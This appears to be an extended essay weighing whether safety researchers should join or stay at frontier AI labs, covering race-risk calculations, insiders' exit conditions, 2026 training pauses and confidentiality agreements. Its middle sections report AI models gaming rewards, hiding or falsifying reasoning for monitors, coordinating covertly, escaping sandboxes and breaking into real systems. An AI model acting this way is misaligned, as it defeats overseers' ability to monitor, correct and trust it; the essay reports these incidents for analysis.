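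One critic of Anthropic accepts that a superintelligence would be slightly less likely to kill everyone if Anthropic controlled it than if anyone else did. The critic still thinks the company does harm by adding to the competition, and guesses that each dollar spent there does about three-quarters as much damage as a dollar spent at an average lab. The critic also sees a substantial chance, though less than half, that Anthropic does the most harm of any lab because its concern for safety gives people false confidence and prevents good regulation. The critic gives no evidence for these guesses, but they show how someone can agree that Anthropic is the most careful lab and still want it to leave the race.

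The inequality omits what a lab can achieve without winning, which is most of what Carlsmith hopes for from Anthropic. *Ten people on the inside* suggests that if an irresponsible company is clearly ahead, responsible ones should perhaps concentrate on safety research that the leader can use. If such research and better industry standards lowered the risk by one point whoever won, a lab could add as much as 2.5 points of risk by intensifying the race before it did net harm. But a company might do much of this work from slightly behind the frontier, where it would put less pressure on its rivals.

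Some jobs at a lab can fail the test even if the lab as a whole passes. Suppose that 1,000 equally useful engineers account for all of a lab's 0.3. Each is worth 0.0015 points, and an engineer who adds more than that to the risk from the race does harm by staying. A safety researcher helps instead by lowering *l*. If the lab has a 30% chance of winning, cutting *l* by 0.01 points is worth 0.003 points, or 0.01 if every other lab adopts the same method.

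Marks says developers continue despite the danger because they believe less responsible rivals would abuse the technology or build it less safely, and because they have commercial incentives. Only the first reason can justify staying in the race on safety grounds. It also covers more than loss of control, because a rival could abuse AI that it controls. Outsiders can't easily tell a lab racing for safety from one racing for money until *c* exceeds the limit, when the lab racing for safety should stop.

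### Conditions for leaving

People who have decided in advance when they would leave are less likely to accept each new danger on the grounds that it is only slightly worse than the last. The table compares insiders' statements of their positions.

| Person | When they would leave | When their company should stop |
|---|---|---|
| Joe Carlsmith, Anthropic | If he can't do roughly the public writing he wants, decides that joining was a mistake, or finds better work elsewhere | It may one day have to drop out alone, but he names no trigger |
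| An Anthropic employee, in an online discussion | If Anthropic is bad for the world on balance, abolishes its oversight trust without a good replacement, seriously or wilfully violates its safety policy, or misleads the public about that policy, or if its leaders lose the employee's trust | None given |
| Evan Hubinger, Anthropic | None given | None given |
| Samuel Marks, Anthropic | None given | None given, though he signed the July letter |
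| Paul Christiano, OpenAI Foundation | None given | Labs should stop improving their algorithms now, until they can protect them |
| Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI | None given | OpenAI will withhold further scaling "as needed" |

The unnamed employee's conditions are the most specific. The employee wrote some of them down before joining, called the list only a sample, and promised not to count pay or pledged donations as a reason to stay. Outsiders can easily check one condition, whether Anthropic has abolished the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which can appoint a majority of its board. But the trust could survive with little influence in practice, which one critic thinks is already the case.

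The condition about the safety policy is weaker than it looks because Anthropic can change the policy through its own procedures, and in February 2026 it dropped a unilateral commitment from it. Another critic asked why the policy's third version didn't count as a violation, and what would count if the company could rewrite a promise whenever it became too burdensome. The employee might reasonably answer that an open revision is more honest than a secret breach. But a researcher who wants a condition that holds under pressure should tie it to a particular safeguard rather than to whichever version of the policy is in force.

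The employee would also leave if Anthropic did more harm than good, whereas Carlsmith would stay if his own work still lowered the risk. Carlsmith's position better fits the calculation for individual jobs. It also makes leaving harder, since almost anyone at a harmful company can find a reason to think they personally improve it.

Carlsmith thinks he is most likely to leave because he could do better work elsewhere, and less likely to leave over the ethics of working at an AI company. This suits his reasons for going, since he joined partly to find out whether Anthropic was the right place for him. Suppose that there is a 30% chance that a full career there would remove 0.01 points more than his best alternative, and a 70% chance that it would remove 0.005 points less. Committing himself for good would then be a mistake:

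0.3 × 0.01 − 0.7 × 0.005 = −0.0005 points

But if a tenth of that time is enough to show him which is true, and he leaves when the answer is bad, he loses only a tenth as much in that case:

0.3 × 0.01 − 0.7 × 0.0005 = 0.00265 points

Joining now does good only because the researcher is prepared to leave. If his colleagues' opinions or his shares in the company made him stay regardless, joining would not do good.

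Hubinger and Marks may have private conditions, and a short social media post is an odd place to list them. An employee might also keep quiet so that the company doesn't learn exactly how far it can go. Silence is a bigger weakness in Christiano's case, because in his statement he asks the world to judge OpenAI by externally verifiable behaviour but doesn't say what behaviour would make him resign.

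A reader asked Carlsmith when Anthropic ought to leave the race. In his post, he says only that such a time may come, and that the company could then turn to advocacy or to alignment research that it gives away. Some answers follow from the race inequality. If Anthropic fell behind and its additional chance of winning dropped from 0.3 to 0.1, the most it could add to the race without doing harm would fall from 1.5 points to 0.5. The case for staying would also weaken if the company began to skip tests, if its releases made rivals hurry, or if those rivals became more careful. Neither Carlsmith nor Pachocki has said how far any of this would have to go to justify leaving. Their colleagues would have to decide that during the race, when stopping would hurt the company most.

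## What insiders have changed, and whether they speed up the race

OpenAI and Anthropic both stopped some of their training in 2026, which gives some evidence of what a lab does when stopping is expensive. In earlier episodes, insiders won promises from their companies or tried to overrule their leaders. It is often hard to tell whether insiders caused what happened, because a company might have become more careful anyway after a frightening accident.

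### The attempt to remove Sam Altman

On 17 November 2023, four of the six members of OpenAI's nonprofit board dismissed Sam Altman, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with them. More than 700 of roughly 770 employees threatened to follow him to Microsoft, which had offered them jobs. Ilya Sutskever, who had voted for the dismissal, signed their letter. Altman returned within five days, and three of the four directors who had dismissed him lost their seats.

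Insiders caused both the dismissal of OpenAI's chief executive and its reversal. The directors gave the staff little explanation, and the staff overruled them. But that took about nine in ten employees, and they were defending their chief executive. Far fewer employees signed the July 2026 letter on pacing, though signing it required much less of them.

Safety may not even have been the issue. A law firm that reviewed the affair for OpenAI concluded in March 2024 that the old directors had acted because they no longer trusted Altman, not because they were worried about product safety or the pace of development. (Given Helen Toner's point about oversight, the two are not entirely separate.)

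### A fifth of the computing power

OpenAI promised its Superalignment team a fifth of the company's computing power over four years. After Sutskever and Jan Leike resigned in May 2024, OpenAI dissolved the team and moved its remaining members to other groups. Fortune reported that month that the team had never come close to getting its promised share and that OpenAI's leaders had repeatedly refused its requests for more computing power.

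The promise was weaker than it sounded because it covered only a fifth of the computing power OpenAI had secured by July 2023, and the company kept buying more. If the total had tripled in a year, that fifth would have been less than 7% of the new total. OpenAI also didn't publish how much it would provide each year, so it was hard to show that the company was behind.

The team still produced some useful research. In December 2023 it published an experiment in which a model about as capable as GPT-2 supervised the much stronger GPT-4, to imitate people supervising an AI smarter than themselves. GPT-4 learned from its supervisor's flawed answers and often did better than the supervisor. Outsiders could not have trained GPT-4 this way. Insiders won a large promise from the company and made good use of the part it delivered, but they couldn't make it deliver the rest.

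### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. Paul Christiano, then a trustee of the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust, wrote the next month that good policies of this kind could "dramatically reduce risk", partly because a company would be more likely to pause if it couldn't build safeguards in time. He added that voluntary policies were no substitute for regulation. Dario Amodei hoped the policy would push competitors to make similar commitments and eventually lead to binding rules.

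Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that in February 2026 Anthropic rolled back its commitment to pause training powerful models if their capabilities outran its ability to control them. The company justified the change with a version of the race argument, saying that the world could end up less safe if one developer paused while others continued.

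Anthropic's promise to pause lasted less than two and a half years. The company probably employs more worried researchers than any other lab, but they didn't stop it from dropping the promise. Some may have supported the decision, since many took their jobs because they accept the race argument.

OpenAI had made a similar commitment in its Preparedness Framework and acted on it in August 2026. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks*, reports that the framework committed the company to pausing development of any model that reached its "Critical" threshold, and that OpenAI had decided its unreleased model Astra presented a critical cybersecurity risk. David Robinson, who later resigned over the company's culture, led the drafting of the framework.

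This is some of the best evidence that safety staff can influence a company through its written policies. Years before Astra existed, they helped define a danger and how OpenAI should respond to it, and OpenAI did roughly what they had written. Anthropic's example may also have helped, in which case Anthropic's policy affected OpenAI more than it affected Anthropic. But OpenAI had other reasons to pause that month, and it is now rewriting the framework.

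### The pauses of 2026

Most of the 2026 pauses affected reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model attempts tasks by trial and error and earns rewards for success. A training environment is one such task, together with its tools and scoring. The table draws on OpenAI's own account, *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), and Anthropic's, *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). For OpenAI's second pause, it also uses Condon's *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (2026) and Reuters' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

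| Company | When | What it stopped | What happened next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | February | Threw away three days of reinforcement learning on its Mythos Preview model, which had begun to game its rewards | Restarted from an earlier version of the model |
| Anthropic | April | Changes to its training environments, for about a month | Flagged problems in over 10% of them and reinstated those once fixed |
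| OpenAI | July and August | Reinforcement learning on the latest models it planned to release, for two weeks | Kept its largest planned run on hold while it did smaller ones |
| Anthropic | August | Higher-risk training environments, for several weeks | Had resumed most of the training by 31 August |
| OpenAI | Late September | Training of its latest and most capable models | Resumed by 23 October |

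Accidents are the obvious explanation for the last three. OpenAI's first pause followed the attack on Hugging Face. Disclosure of that attack led Anthropic to search its records, where it found that Claude models had broken into real computer systems during outside tests. According to Reuters, OpenAI's second pause came after a research model used a configuration error to gain limited access to the internet.

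Employees may have added to the pressure. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* that both companies paused partly in response to the July letter. The article also quotes Roon, a commentator widely believed to work at OpenAI, who asked whether the pauses were a "success story" for the letter and hoped that next time the labs would act before losing control of anything. But immediately after the attack, probably before the letter appeared, OpenAI stopped its models from running code in its research clusters.

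Andrew Freedman, who runs the AI safety nonprofit Fathom, argued that even more of OpenAI's researchers would have left if the company had not paused. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) lists several who had recently gone, including the head of safety systems, Johannes Heidecke. If Freedman is right, those who stayed had influence partly because others had shown they were willing to leave. Staying and resigning are usually debated as rival strategies, but here each may have made the other more effective.

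Anthropic's actions in February and April are better evidence of insiders' influence because they came before the summer's accidents and the letter. Staff noticed Mythos Preview writing notes to "the reviewer" during tasks that had no reviewer, a sign that it had learned to please whoever scored its work. In spring they also found that some training had accidentally rewarded models for the content of their written reasoning, which could teach them to hide their thinking. The company then stopped changing its environments and rebuilt the system that produced them. It also moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work, and some researchers from pretraining and reinforcement learning to security and safeguards.

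This resembles Neel Nanda's account of how safety staff get things done, though on a larger scale than he described. Anthropic was explaining its conduct after an embarrassing summer, so it had a strong incentive to choose flattering examples. It would also have had commercial reasons to fix training that rewarded cheating, since customers don't want a model that cheats.

### How much the pauses slowed the labs

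Joe Carlsmith was wary of relying on Anthropic to act well when doing so would cripple the company. The pauses weren't crippling, but OpenAI wrote of "great cost and delays to frontier research" and estimated that its new monitoring would add roughly 20% to the computing power needed to run the models it monitors.

Both companies kept working on stronger models, and Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) summed up their position as "neither is stopping". OpenAI later told reporters that it had begun training a model significantly more powerful than Astra ten days after announcing its first pause. Steven Adler, who left OpenAI in 2024, called the pauses a good first step but told Nolan that the industry needs predictable, verifiable pacing, "not just ad hoc decisions to slow down."

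Both labs paused some training for weeks without an agreement, and neither dropped out of the race. A careful lab can therefore slow down a little by itself, although this doesn't show that it could stop for a year.

OpenAI's second pause led to stronger safeguards. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* describes building an offline environment for its models and having its strongest agents try to break its isolation. The agents found ways to escape hardened virtual machines, reach the internet and communicate between tasks that should have been isolated. OpenAI might have found these weaknesses without pausing, but a lab has more time to look when it isn't trying to finish a training run.

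### What the safety staff missed

Both companies had safety teams when the accidents happened. According to Forlini, OpenAI staff said that the company's agents had worked together for months before the Hugging Face attack, leaving notes on a message board that no employee knew about. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that agents had gained administrator-level access to part of the company's cloud systems. OpenAI had concentrated its monitoring on the training and internal use it considered most dangerous, so it did not monitor other runs that used tools.

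Anthropic had a serious failure of its own from May 2025 to April 2026, when the filters that should stop its models from helping with biological weapons weren't running on conversations with contractors. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* gives the number of conversations as 133 million. The company had plenty of employees who cared about such dangers, but nobody fixed the gap for eleven months. Robinson's complaint that AI companies lack people with experience of running dangerous systems therefore seems to apply to Anthropic too, since people don't gain that experience by being worried enough to join a lab.

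These failures show that having worried people inside a company falls far short of controlling it. They don't show that safety teams are useless, because nobody can count the accidents those teams prevented.

### METR's review

In August 2026 Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low". Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes assessed this claim for the evaluator METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). Their best guess was that Anthropic was right, but mainly because its models weren't yet capable enough to cause such harm, and less because of its safeguards and alignment training.

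They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. They also thought, based on examples the company left out of the public version, that its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

METR's finding is awkward for people who stay at Anthropic to make it safer. If the risk is low mainly because the models are limited, safety staff are not yet providing most of the protection, and their colleagues are working to remove those limitations. The staff can reply that they are preparing for later models, and that nobody should expect the work to be finished. The finding is compatible with that reply, but it makes Anthropic's low risk so far poor evidence that the preparations will succeed.

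Jurkovic and colleagues call their review relatively lightweight, and they relied only on Anthropic's internal report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication or removed passages but did neither. In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) gave a similar verdict on the danger from AI doing AI research. METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low but thought the models might already have crossed the company's own early-warning threshold.

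### Models that staff think are too dangerous to release

By late November, many employees of Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believed that their companies' strongest internal models could be released safely. Mills (2026) reports this in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, citing more than two dozen people familiar with the internal debates. They said the models were difficult or even impossible to contain in internal tests, and that the most advanced ones sometimes hid their reasoning or wrote a misleading version for the monitors. Some insiders thought the problem could be fixed, while others said the companies should stop training new models entirely.

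Worried staff have clearly influenced what the companies discuss, but it is much less clear that they are influencing what the companies do. Several told Mills they feared that executives would put profit before safety or had lost touch with how serious the danger was. In September Evan Hubinger, the head of alignment science at the most safety-conscious lab, had written that development was "quickly becoming too fast for us to keep safe", which suggests that he has not been able to slow it enough by working there.

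One proposal is to keep the strongest models inside the companies. This would protect the public from misuse, but it wouldn't stop a lab from using a model to build the next one, and neither does the safety committee's veto on releases. Anthropic's spokesperson told Mills, "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe," and said the company had delayed the pretraining of a recent model to improve security. OpenAI said it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases.

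Mills doesn't say what share of staff her sources represent, and alarmed people have more reason to talk to a reporter. But two dozen sources are enough to show that the debate is real, and neither company denies that in the reply she reports.

### Safety researchers and the start of the race

Some critics accept that insiders have made the labs somewhat safer but think they did far more harm by speeding up AI. The strongest version of this criticism concerns the people who later founded Anthropic. Amodei co-led the OpenAI team that developed GPT-2 and GPT-3, and several other future founders worked on those models.

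According to the journalist Karen Hao, Amodei had a safety reason for wanting bigger language models. He hoped to align AI with human preferences, and for that he needed a model that could hold "a meaningful conversation about human values". He wanted to train GPT-3 on all ten thousand chips in a new Microsoft supercomputer, when researchers considered a few dozen a large number. Some colleagues preferred to scale up gradually, but Amodei argued that OpenAI should build the model as fast as possible and delay its release, which would give the company time to make it safe before anyone else caught up.

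The plan depended on nobody copying the model and on OpenAI not selling it too soon. But OpenAI offered customers access to GPT-3 in June 2020, reportedly against Amodei's wishes. His team had also published the "scaling laws", which describe how a model's performance improves with more data, computing power and parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model). GPT-3 drew the attention of researchers at Google, DeepMind, Meta and several Chinese companies.

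Amodei and his colleagues then left OpenAI, partly over safety, and founded Anthropic in 2021, which gave OpenAI another competitor. Elon Musk and Altman had also added a competitor to the race when they founded OpenAI in 2015 because they distrusted DeepMind under Google. Both groups thought frontier AI would be safer if they developed it themselves.

Anthropic showed restraint at first. It had trained a first version of Claude by spring 2022 but used it for safety research instead of releasing it. That decision was probably expensive, and it didn't prevent the boom that followed when OpenAI released ChatGPT in November and captured the market. Anthropic's restraint didn't last long after that. By April 2023 it was telling investors that it planned to spend a billion dollars on a model ten times more capable than the best available.

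### When a safety technique improves the product

Reinforcement learning from human feedback is the standard example of safety research that sped up the race. Christiano, Amodei, Leike and others introduced the modern version in 2017. It works in three steps:

1. People compare pairs of a model's answers and choose the better one.
2. A second model learns to predict their choices.
3. The first model trains by reinforcement learning to give answers that the second model rates highly.

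The safety researchers wanted a way to teach AI goals that are hard to write down, but their method also makes models much more useful. In 2022 OpenAI found that people preferred the answers of a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained this way to those of the original GPT-3, which was over a hundred times larger, with 175 billion parameters. OpenAI later used the method to train ChatGPT.

Critics also argue that the technique did little for safety, because companies would have trained their models to behave acceptably anyway to satisfy customers and regulators. But if companies would have developed something similar anyway, the technique can't have sped up ChatGPT much either. The critics would have to show that safety researchers found the technique years early, and that those years helped the companies more than they helped safety.

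### Whether progress would have come anyway

Defenders reply that someone would soon have built large language models whatever OpenAI did. Google had invented the Transformer in 2017 and had more money and computing power. Sutskever, Altman and others at OpenAI also wanted to scale up, so the company would probably have done it without Amodei, perhaps more slowly.

The history before ChatGPT supports this reply less than one might expect. Jeff Dean, who led Google's AI research, urged his division to combine its efforts on one giant model, but he did not persuade executives until ChatGPT frightened them. A Chinese researcher told Hao that before ChatGPT, no team in China could have raised even a billion dollars for something so speculative. One critic guesses that OpenAI brought a product like ChatGPT forward by at least a few years. The evidence suggests that OpenAI sped up development somewhat,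 but nobody can tell whether by one year or five.

Whatever the figure, it doesn't apply to someone who joins a lab today. In 2019 a few people could persuade a company to try something that nobody else would pay for. By 2026 several of the world's richest companies were paying for it, so one more engineer now changes the pace much less. The founders of Anthropic may have done harm at OpenAI in 2019 even if the people they hire now do good.

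Some defenders say that speeding up early was good. Chips keep improving, and if nobody had trained large models for several years, the first company to try could have jumped from something like GPT-2 to something far beyond GPT-4 almost at once, leaving society no weaker systems to learn from. Researchers call this a "hardware overhang". Christiano thinks in hindsight that the effect was real, and guesses that avoiding it was worth more than all the extra safety research that slower progress would have allowed.

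Christiano helped invent the technique that critics blame, so he has an interest in this conclusion. The argument also assumes that the chips would have arrived anyway. AI companies' orders led Nvidia to make more chips and Microsoft to build more data centres, so training large models early increased the supply.

### Whether alignment research needs the best models

If alignment research advances together with capabilities, as Jakub Pachocki argues, faster progress brings useful research forward as well as danger. Whether this is a good trade depends on how much time is left. Suppose that *T* years of research would remain before superintelligence, and that a lab's work shortens this by *d* years. To get as much done in the shorter time, researchers must become more productive by a factor of

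*T* / (*T* − *d*)

With ten years left, losing one means that better models must make research 11% more productive, which seems easy. With three years left, losing one means that they must make it 50% more productive. The argument was therefore much stronger in 2019 than it is for someone who expects superintelligence by 2030. (If the field is growing, the last year is also the one with the most researchers, so losing it costs more than this.)

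Some research does need a lab. Anthropic deliberately trained a model on 80 of its own environments in which models could cheat. In simulations, the model tried to break out of its test environment and attack other systems, and it tampered with its own reward. The company's production models didn't misbehave to the same degree. An outside group could run a similar experiment with invented tasks but couldn't show that a real company's training data has this effect. The finding helps Anthropic make models that are safer and, for the same reason, better products.

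One safety researcher outside Anthropic thinks it was probably good that the company pushed the frontier, and that the world might be worse if its staff had resisted. The researcher also thinks Anthropic's leaders were either dishonest or very bad at predicting their own behaviour when they gave people the impression that they wouldn't push the frontier. Someone can approve of the acceleration and still conclude that employees shouldn't rely on their leaders' promises.

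### What nobody can observe

Measuring the insiders' effect would require an otherwise identical OpenAI without them. Comparing existing labs is a poor substitute, because worried researchers choose companies that are already careful. If Anthropic behaves better than its rivals, its safety staff may be the reason, or its founders may be responsible for both the better behaviour and the hiring of those staff.

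Comparing a lab with its own past doesn't reliably show what insiders changed either. OpenAI lost its Superalignment team in 2024 and had its worst known accident in 2026, but its models had become far more capable in the meantime. Anthropic kept its safety researchers and also had accidents.

Outsiders also see only the failures that a company finds and discloses. Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts for cases in which Claude had broken into real systems, and reported three. That search had missed some of the relevant files, and Anthropic found a fourth case in August while gathering transcripts for METR. Successes can also stay hidden. On 14 August, Anthropic said it would not need to pause its most capable models if it followed its safeguards. It did not disclose until the end of the month that it had stopped its riskier training for several weeks.

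Insiders' testimony is also unreliable because whether researchers stay can depend on how much influence they have. Suppose that five of a lab's ten safety researchers have real influence and stay, while the other five have none and leave. Those who stayed will say that the job works, and those who left will say that it is futile. All ten would be telling the truth, but a new recruit who heard from only one group would not learn that the odds of having influence were even. Companies also decide who stays. OpenAI accused the three safety researchers it fired in October of a "breach of trust", while they accused it of putting its corporate interests before safety, according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026).

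Giving outsiders more access helps only to a degree. In autumn 2026, METR examined extensive private data on how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) explains that METR could publish its main conclusions about risk, but that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it was protecting confidential information that could accelerate other developers, which is a respectable safety reason but also a commercial one. Even with the full data, researchers at both METR and Anthropic were very unsure how to interpret it.

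## Pay, confidentiality and freedom to speak

Most of what outsiders know about the labs comes from current and former employees. A lab can influence what they say by restricting their public statements, paying them in shares and surrounding them with colleagues who believe in the work. A researcher who keeps quiet because of a contract still knows what they think, but money and colleagues can change a researcher's views, which is harder to notice, even for the researcher.

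### Promises not to criticise

A non-disparagement agreement is a promise not to criticise someone, even when the criticism is true and reveals no secrets. OpenAI used to ask departing employees to sign one. The journalist Kelsey Piper, who had seen the document, wrote that it bound them for life and that even acknowledging its existence would violate it (quoted in Willison, 2024). Anyone who refused to sign, or who signed and then broke the promise, could lose all their vested equity (the shares they had already earned).

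Daniel Kokotajlo refused to sign when he left in 2024. Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026), in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*, value the shares he risked at nearly $2 million. The shares reportedly made up 85% of his family's net worth.

OpenAI backed down after the press reported on it. It said it had never cancelled anyone's vested equity and wouldn't do so if people declined to sign. When Vox asked whether this was a change of policy, the company replied only that the statement "reflects reality", according to Futurism. The threat could have kept people quiet even if OpenAI never carried it out.

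OpenAI then released former employees from these promises unless the company had also promised not to criticise them. Piper thought these mutual agreements covered Ilya Sutskever and probably Anthropic's leaders. If she was right about Anthropic, some of the people best placed to compare the two companies still couldn't speak freely about OpenAI.

Few of the former employees whom OpenAI released from non-disparagement agreements said so publicly, so outsiders couldn't tell who was still bound. *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI*, a post that asked former employees to clarify their position, listed several who had moved into government, including Paul Christiano. It argued that people could hardly evaluate or regulate AI while legally barred from criticising a leading lab. One reader objected that most such jobs don't involve public criticism. That is fair, because an official can test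 a model and report the result to colleagues without criticising its maker in public. But if the official can't mention the agreement, those colleagues can't take it into account when they assess the report.

Christiano first discussed his agreement publicly in September 2026, when a reader asked about it after he joined the OpenAI Foundation's board. He said he had signed the standard agreement, but he rejected the reader's summary of what it meant in law and in practice. He also said that he had no OpenAI equity when he joined the government and has none now. OpenAI therefore couldn't have threatened to take his equity by then. But he had left the company in 2021, so the agreement was about three years old when OpenAI began releasing people from it, and the public didn't know he had signed it.

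Anthropic also had secret agreements. One former employee said theirs explicitly forbade them to discuss its existence or terms, though Anthropic had since released them from it. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder, said the company had never tied such agreements to vested equity and that anyone who had signed one could now say so. He added that Anthropic would continue to honour its mutual agreements. Its agreements were less coercive than OpenAI's, but because they were secret, outsiders still couldn't tell whether a former employee had no complaints or had promised not to make any.

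### Confidentiality and the law

Former employees who aren't bound by a non-disparagement agreement can say that a lab is reckless, but confidentiality agreements may still prevent them from revealing the evidence. In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind complained in an open letter that broad confidentiality agreements "block us from voicing our concerns". Sayidali and colleagues explain that ordinary whistleblower laws didn't help because they protect people who report lawbreaking, and the risks that worried the signers weren't illegal.

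California has since passed an AI safety law with whistleblower protections. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) reports that late amendments narrowed who qualifies and weakened safeguards that critics had wanted.

OpenAI dismissed Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni in the autumn of 2026. The company said they had "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information", according to CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"* (2026). The researchers called the stated reasons pretexts, and said OpenAI was punishing them for being outspoken about safety or for working with outside researchers. NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) reports that OpenAI denies this.

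Korbak and colleagues give a different explanation for each case:

- Korbak was the technical contact for METR during its investigation of the Hugging Face attack. He says he followed the rules as they stood, while the company was still writing its policies for such an investigation.
- Balesni was working with other companies on commitments to keep models' reasoning readable. He says senior people at OpenAI supported this and that he removed sensitive details before sharing documents.
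- Wang had access to an executive's email for recruiting. She says she had asked the IT department to remove it, opened a sensitive message by accident and reported this within minutes.

OpenAI may know of facts that contradict these accounts, and outsiders can't judge the dismissals without knowing what the three employees shared. But remaining staff who don't know what they can safely tell an outside evaluator will probably say less than the rules allow. The three asked OpenAI to set out clearly how employees may work with outside safety groups, which would help whether or not the dismissals were justified.

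The law probably wouldn't have protected them. *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions* (Nolan, 2026) quotes Charlie Bullock of the research group LawAI, who said California protects whistleblowers who go to the government or law enforcement, or who report a problem inside their company. He knew of no law that protects disclosures to private groups or the press, and thought there probably shouldn't be one. A worried researcher therefore takes a bigger legal risk by talking to a private group like METR than to a government official, even though METR may understand the evidence best and the official may not understand it at all.

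Even a legally protected employee may find it hard to prove why they lost their job. In January 2026 OpenAI fired a senior safety executive within weeks after she objected to a product launch. The company said she had discriminated against a male colleague, which she denies. Sayidali and colleagues point out that almost nobody in her position could prove retaliation, and that everyone still at the company can see this.

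### Permission to speak

Joe Carlsmith had written publicly about AI for years, so he agreed on terms for his public writing before he joined Anthropic. The company must approve any public writing specifically about his work there. He can publish anything else, including essays on AI, if he makes clear that he is speaking only for himself. He also informally tells the communications staff what he plans to write on AI. He still expects some constraints, including social pressure, the need to protect confidential information and the extra scrutiny that a lab employee's opinions attract.

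These terms are generous, but Carlsmith works on Claude's constitution, so Anthropic can veto what he publishes about the subject he has the most inside knowledge of. His general essays on the danger of AI are therefore better evidence of what he thinks than anything he publishes about how well the constitution works.

Most employees have no such arrangement. In 2025, two supporters of a ban on AGI published an appeal to those who would privately prefer a ban to the present race. They made a separate request of each of three groups:

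- worried employees should say publicly that a coordinated halt would be better, even if they keep working in the meantime
- employees with influence should get their lab to promise not to retaliate, and say so publicly if they fail
- everyone else should praise people who join a lab and speak out, and doubt the motives of those who join and stay quiet

One argument for speaking publicly is that a halt to AI development is impossible while nobody knows how many others want one. An employee can say, "If any lab must win, let it be us," and still ask the world to stop all of them. The employee might lose something by saying this, which is part of the statement's value, because outsiders otherwise can't tell someone trying to reduce the risk from someone who just wants an interesting, well-paid job.

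Asking people to praise those who speak out partly defeats this purpose. If a worried employee's friends reward them for calling for a ban, the employee sacrifices less by making the statement, and it becomes less convincing. One reader also feared that people would feel pressured to say more extreme things than they believed. The appeal's co-author replied that they had never meant to force anyone to support something they didn't believe in.

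The Google DeepMind safety researcher who defended lab jobs in the debate that followed declined to do what the appeal asked. They explained that employees of a large company get permission to give interviews partly because managers trust them not to give journalists a damaging headline. Communications staff often insist on the right to edit podcasts. Researchers can sometimes express an alarming idea in jargon, such as "self-exfiltration" instead of "escape the data center". The researcher thought someone who kept calling the race insane would probably lose permission to talk to the media, perhaps after a warning. The company might fire them only if they kept giving interviews after being told to stop.

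The advocate of a global halt in that debate replied that they were only asking researchers to say, in a friendly aside before or after the technical discussion, that the situation is ridiculous and stopping would be better. They considered a cheerful interview without such a remark a form of safetywashing, and thought a lab that punished the remark was probably a worse place to work than the researcher's next best option.

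The DeepMind researcher thought this read too much into a media policy. The staff who approve interviews, whose job is to avoid bad press, have little to do with how the company trains its models. The researcher was more worried that senior managers would come to see safety staff as "radical troublemakers" and stop listening to them, and preferred to argue the case inside the company.

This is a reasonable defence of keeping quiet, but it makes the public statements of people who act on it less informative. The researcher accepted this, and said audiences should assume that anyone representing a large company isn't fully speaking their mind. Silence is also harder to interpret when people at a lab are less free to speak. Suppose 50 of 100 safety researchers privately want a halt. If only 5 of them say so, 45 of the 95 who stay quiet (47%) want a halt. If speaking were safe and 40 of them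 said so, only 10 of the 60 who stayed quiet (17%) would want one.

Formal rules only partly explain why people stay quiet. A researcher who had worked at both OpenAI and DeepMind recalled a "vague miasma of fear" about talking publicly. They still felt it at OpenAI even when they hardly cared whether they stayed. An Anthropic employee who favours a global moratorium said that saying so inside the company had few consequences for them, but they didn't expect this to be true at other labs.

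By 2026 insiders were speaking more openly. The DeepMind researcher had said they would be "pretty shocked" if more than 50 lab employees publicly asked the world to shut down every lab, including their own. More than a thousand signed the July 2026 letter, though it asked for much less and many signatories still withheld their names.

In September, Evan Hubinger and Samuel Marks posted their warnings about superintelligence under their own names. Hubinger had already published a blunt essay on alignment in 2025 and kept his job, so Anthropic evidently tolerates such statements, at least from senior staff. But both men were mainly describing a problem that every lab has. An employee takes a greater risk by saying that their own company skipped a test or misled a regulator, and the two men's posts don't show whether Anthropic would tolerate that.

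Directors also have to be careful about what they say. Christiano told readers of his statement on joining the OpenAI Foundation that he had softened its tone because of his position. One reader found this funny when the newspapers were full of stories about AI agents committing crimes. Another thought the disclosure was useful because readers could allow for the softening, and still found the statement stark by Christiano's standards. Readers know that his real opinion is probably more alarming than the statement, but they can't tell by how much.

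### Shares that reward staying

Frontier labs pay much of their staff's income in shares, which usually vest (become the employee's own) in stages. According to Jacob Coxon, nothing vests at Anthropic until an employee has been there for six months. After the first vesting date, more shares at these labs typically vest every few months, so employees usually have another batch to wait for.

Coxon left Anthropic after four months and got no shares. He told Axios, "I no longer have anything to gain by juicing up Anthropic's valuation." This is a good answer to people who thought his warning was marketing. He still owns shares in OpenAI, but he criticised OpenAI too, and had nothing obvious to gain by hurting its reputation.

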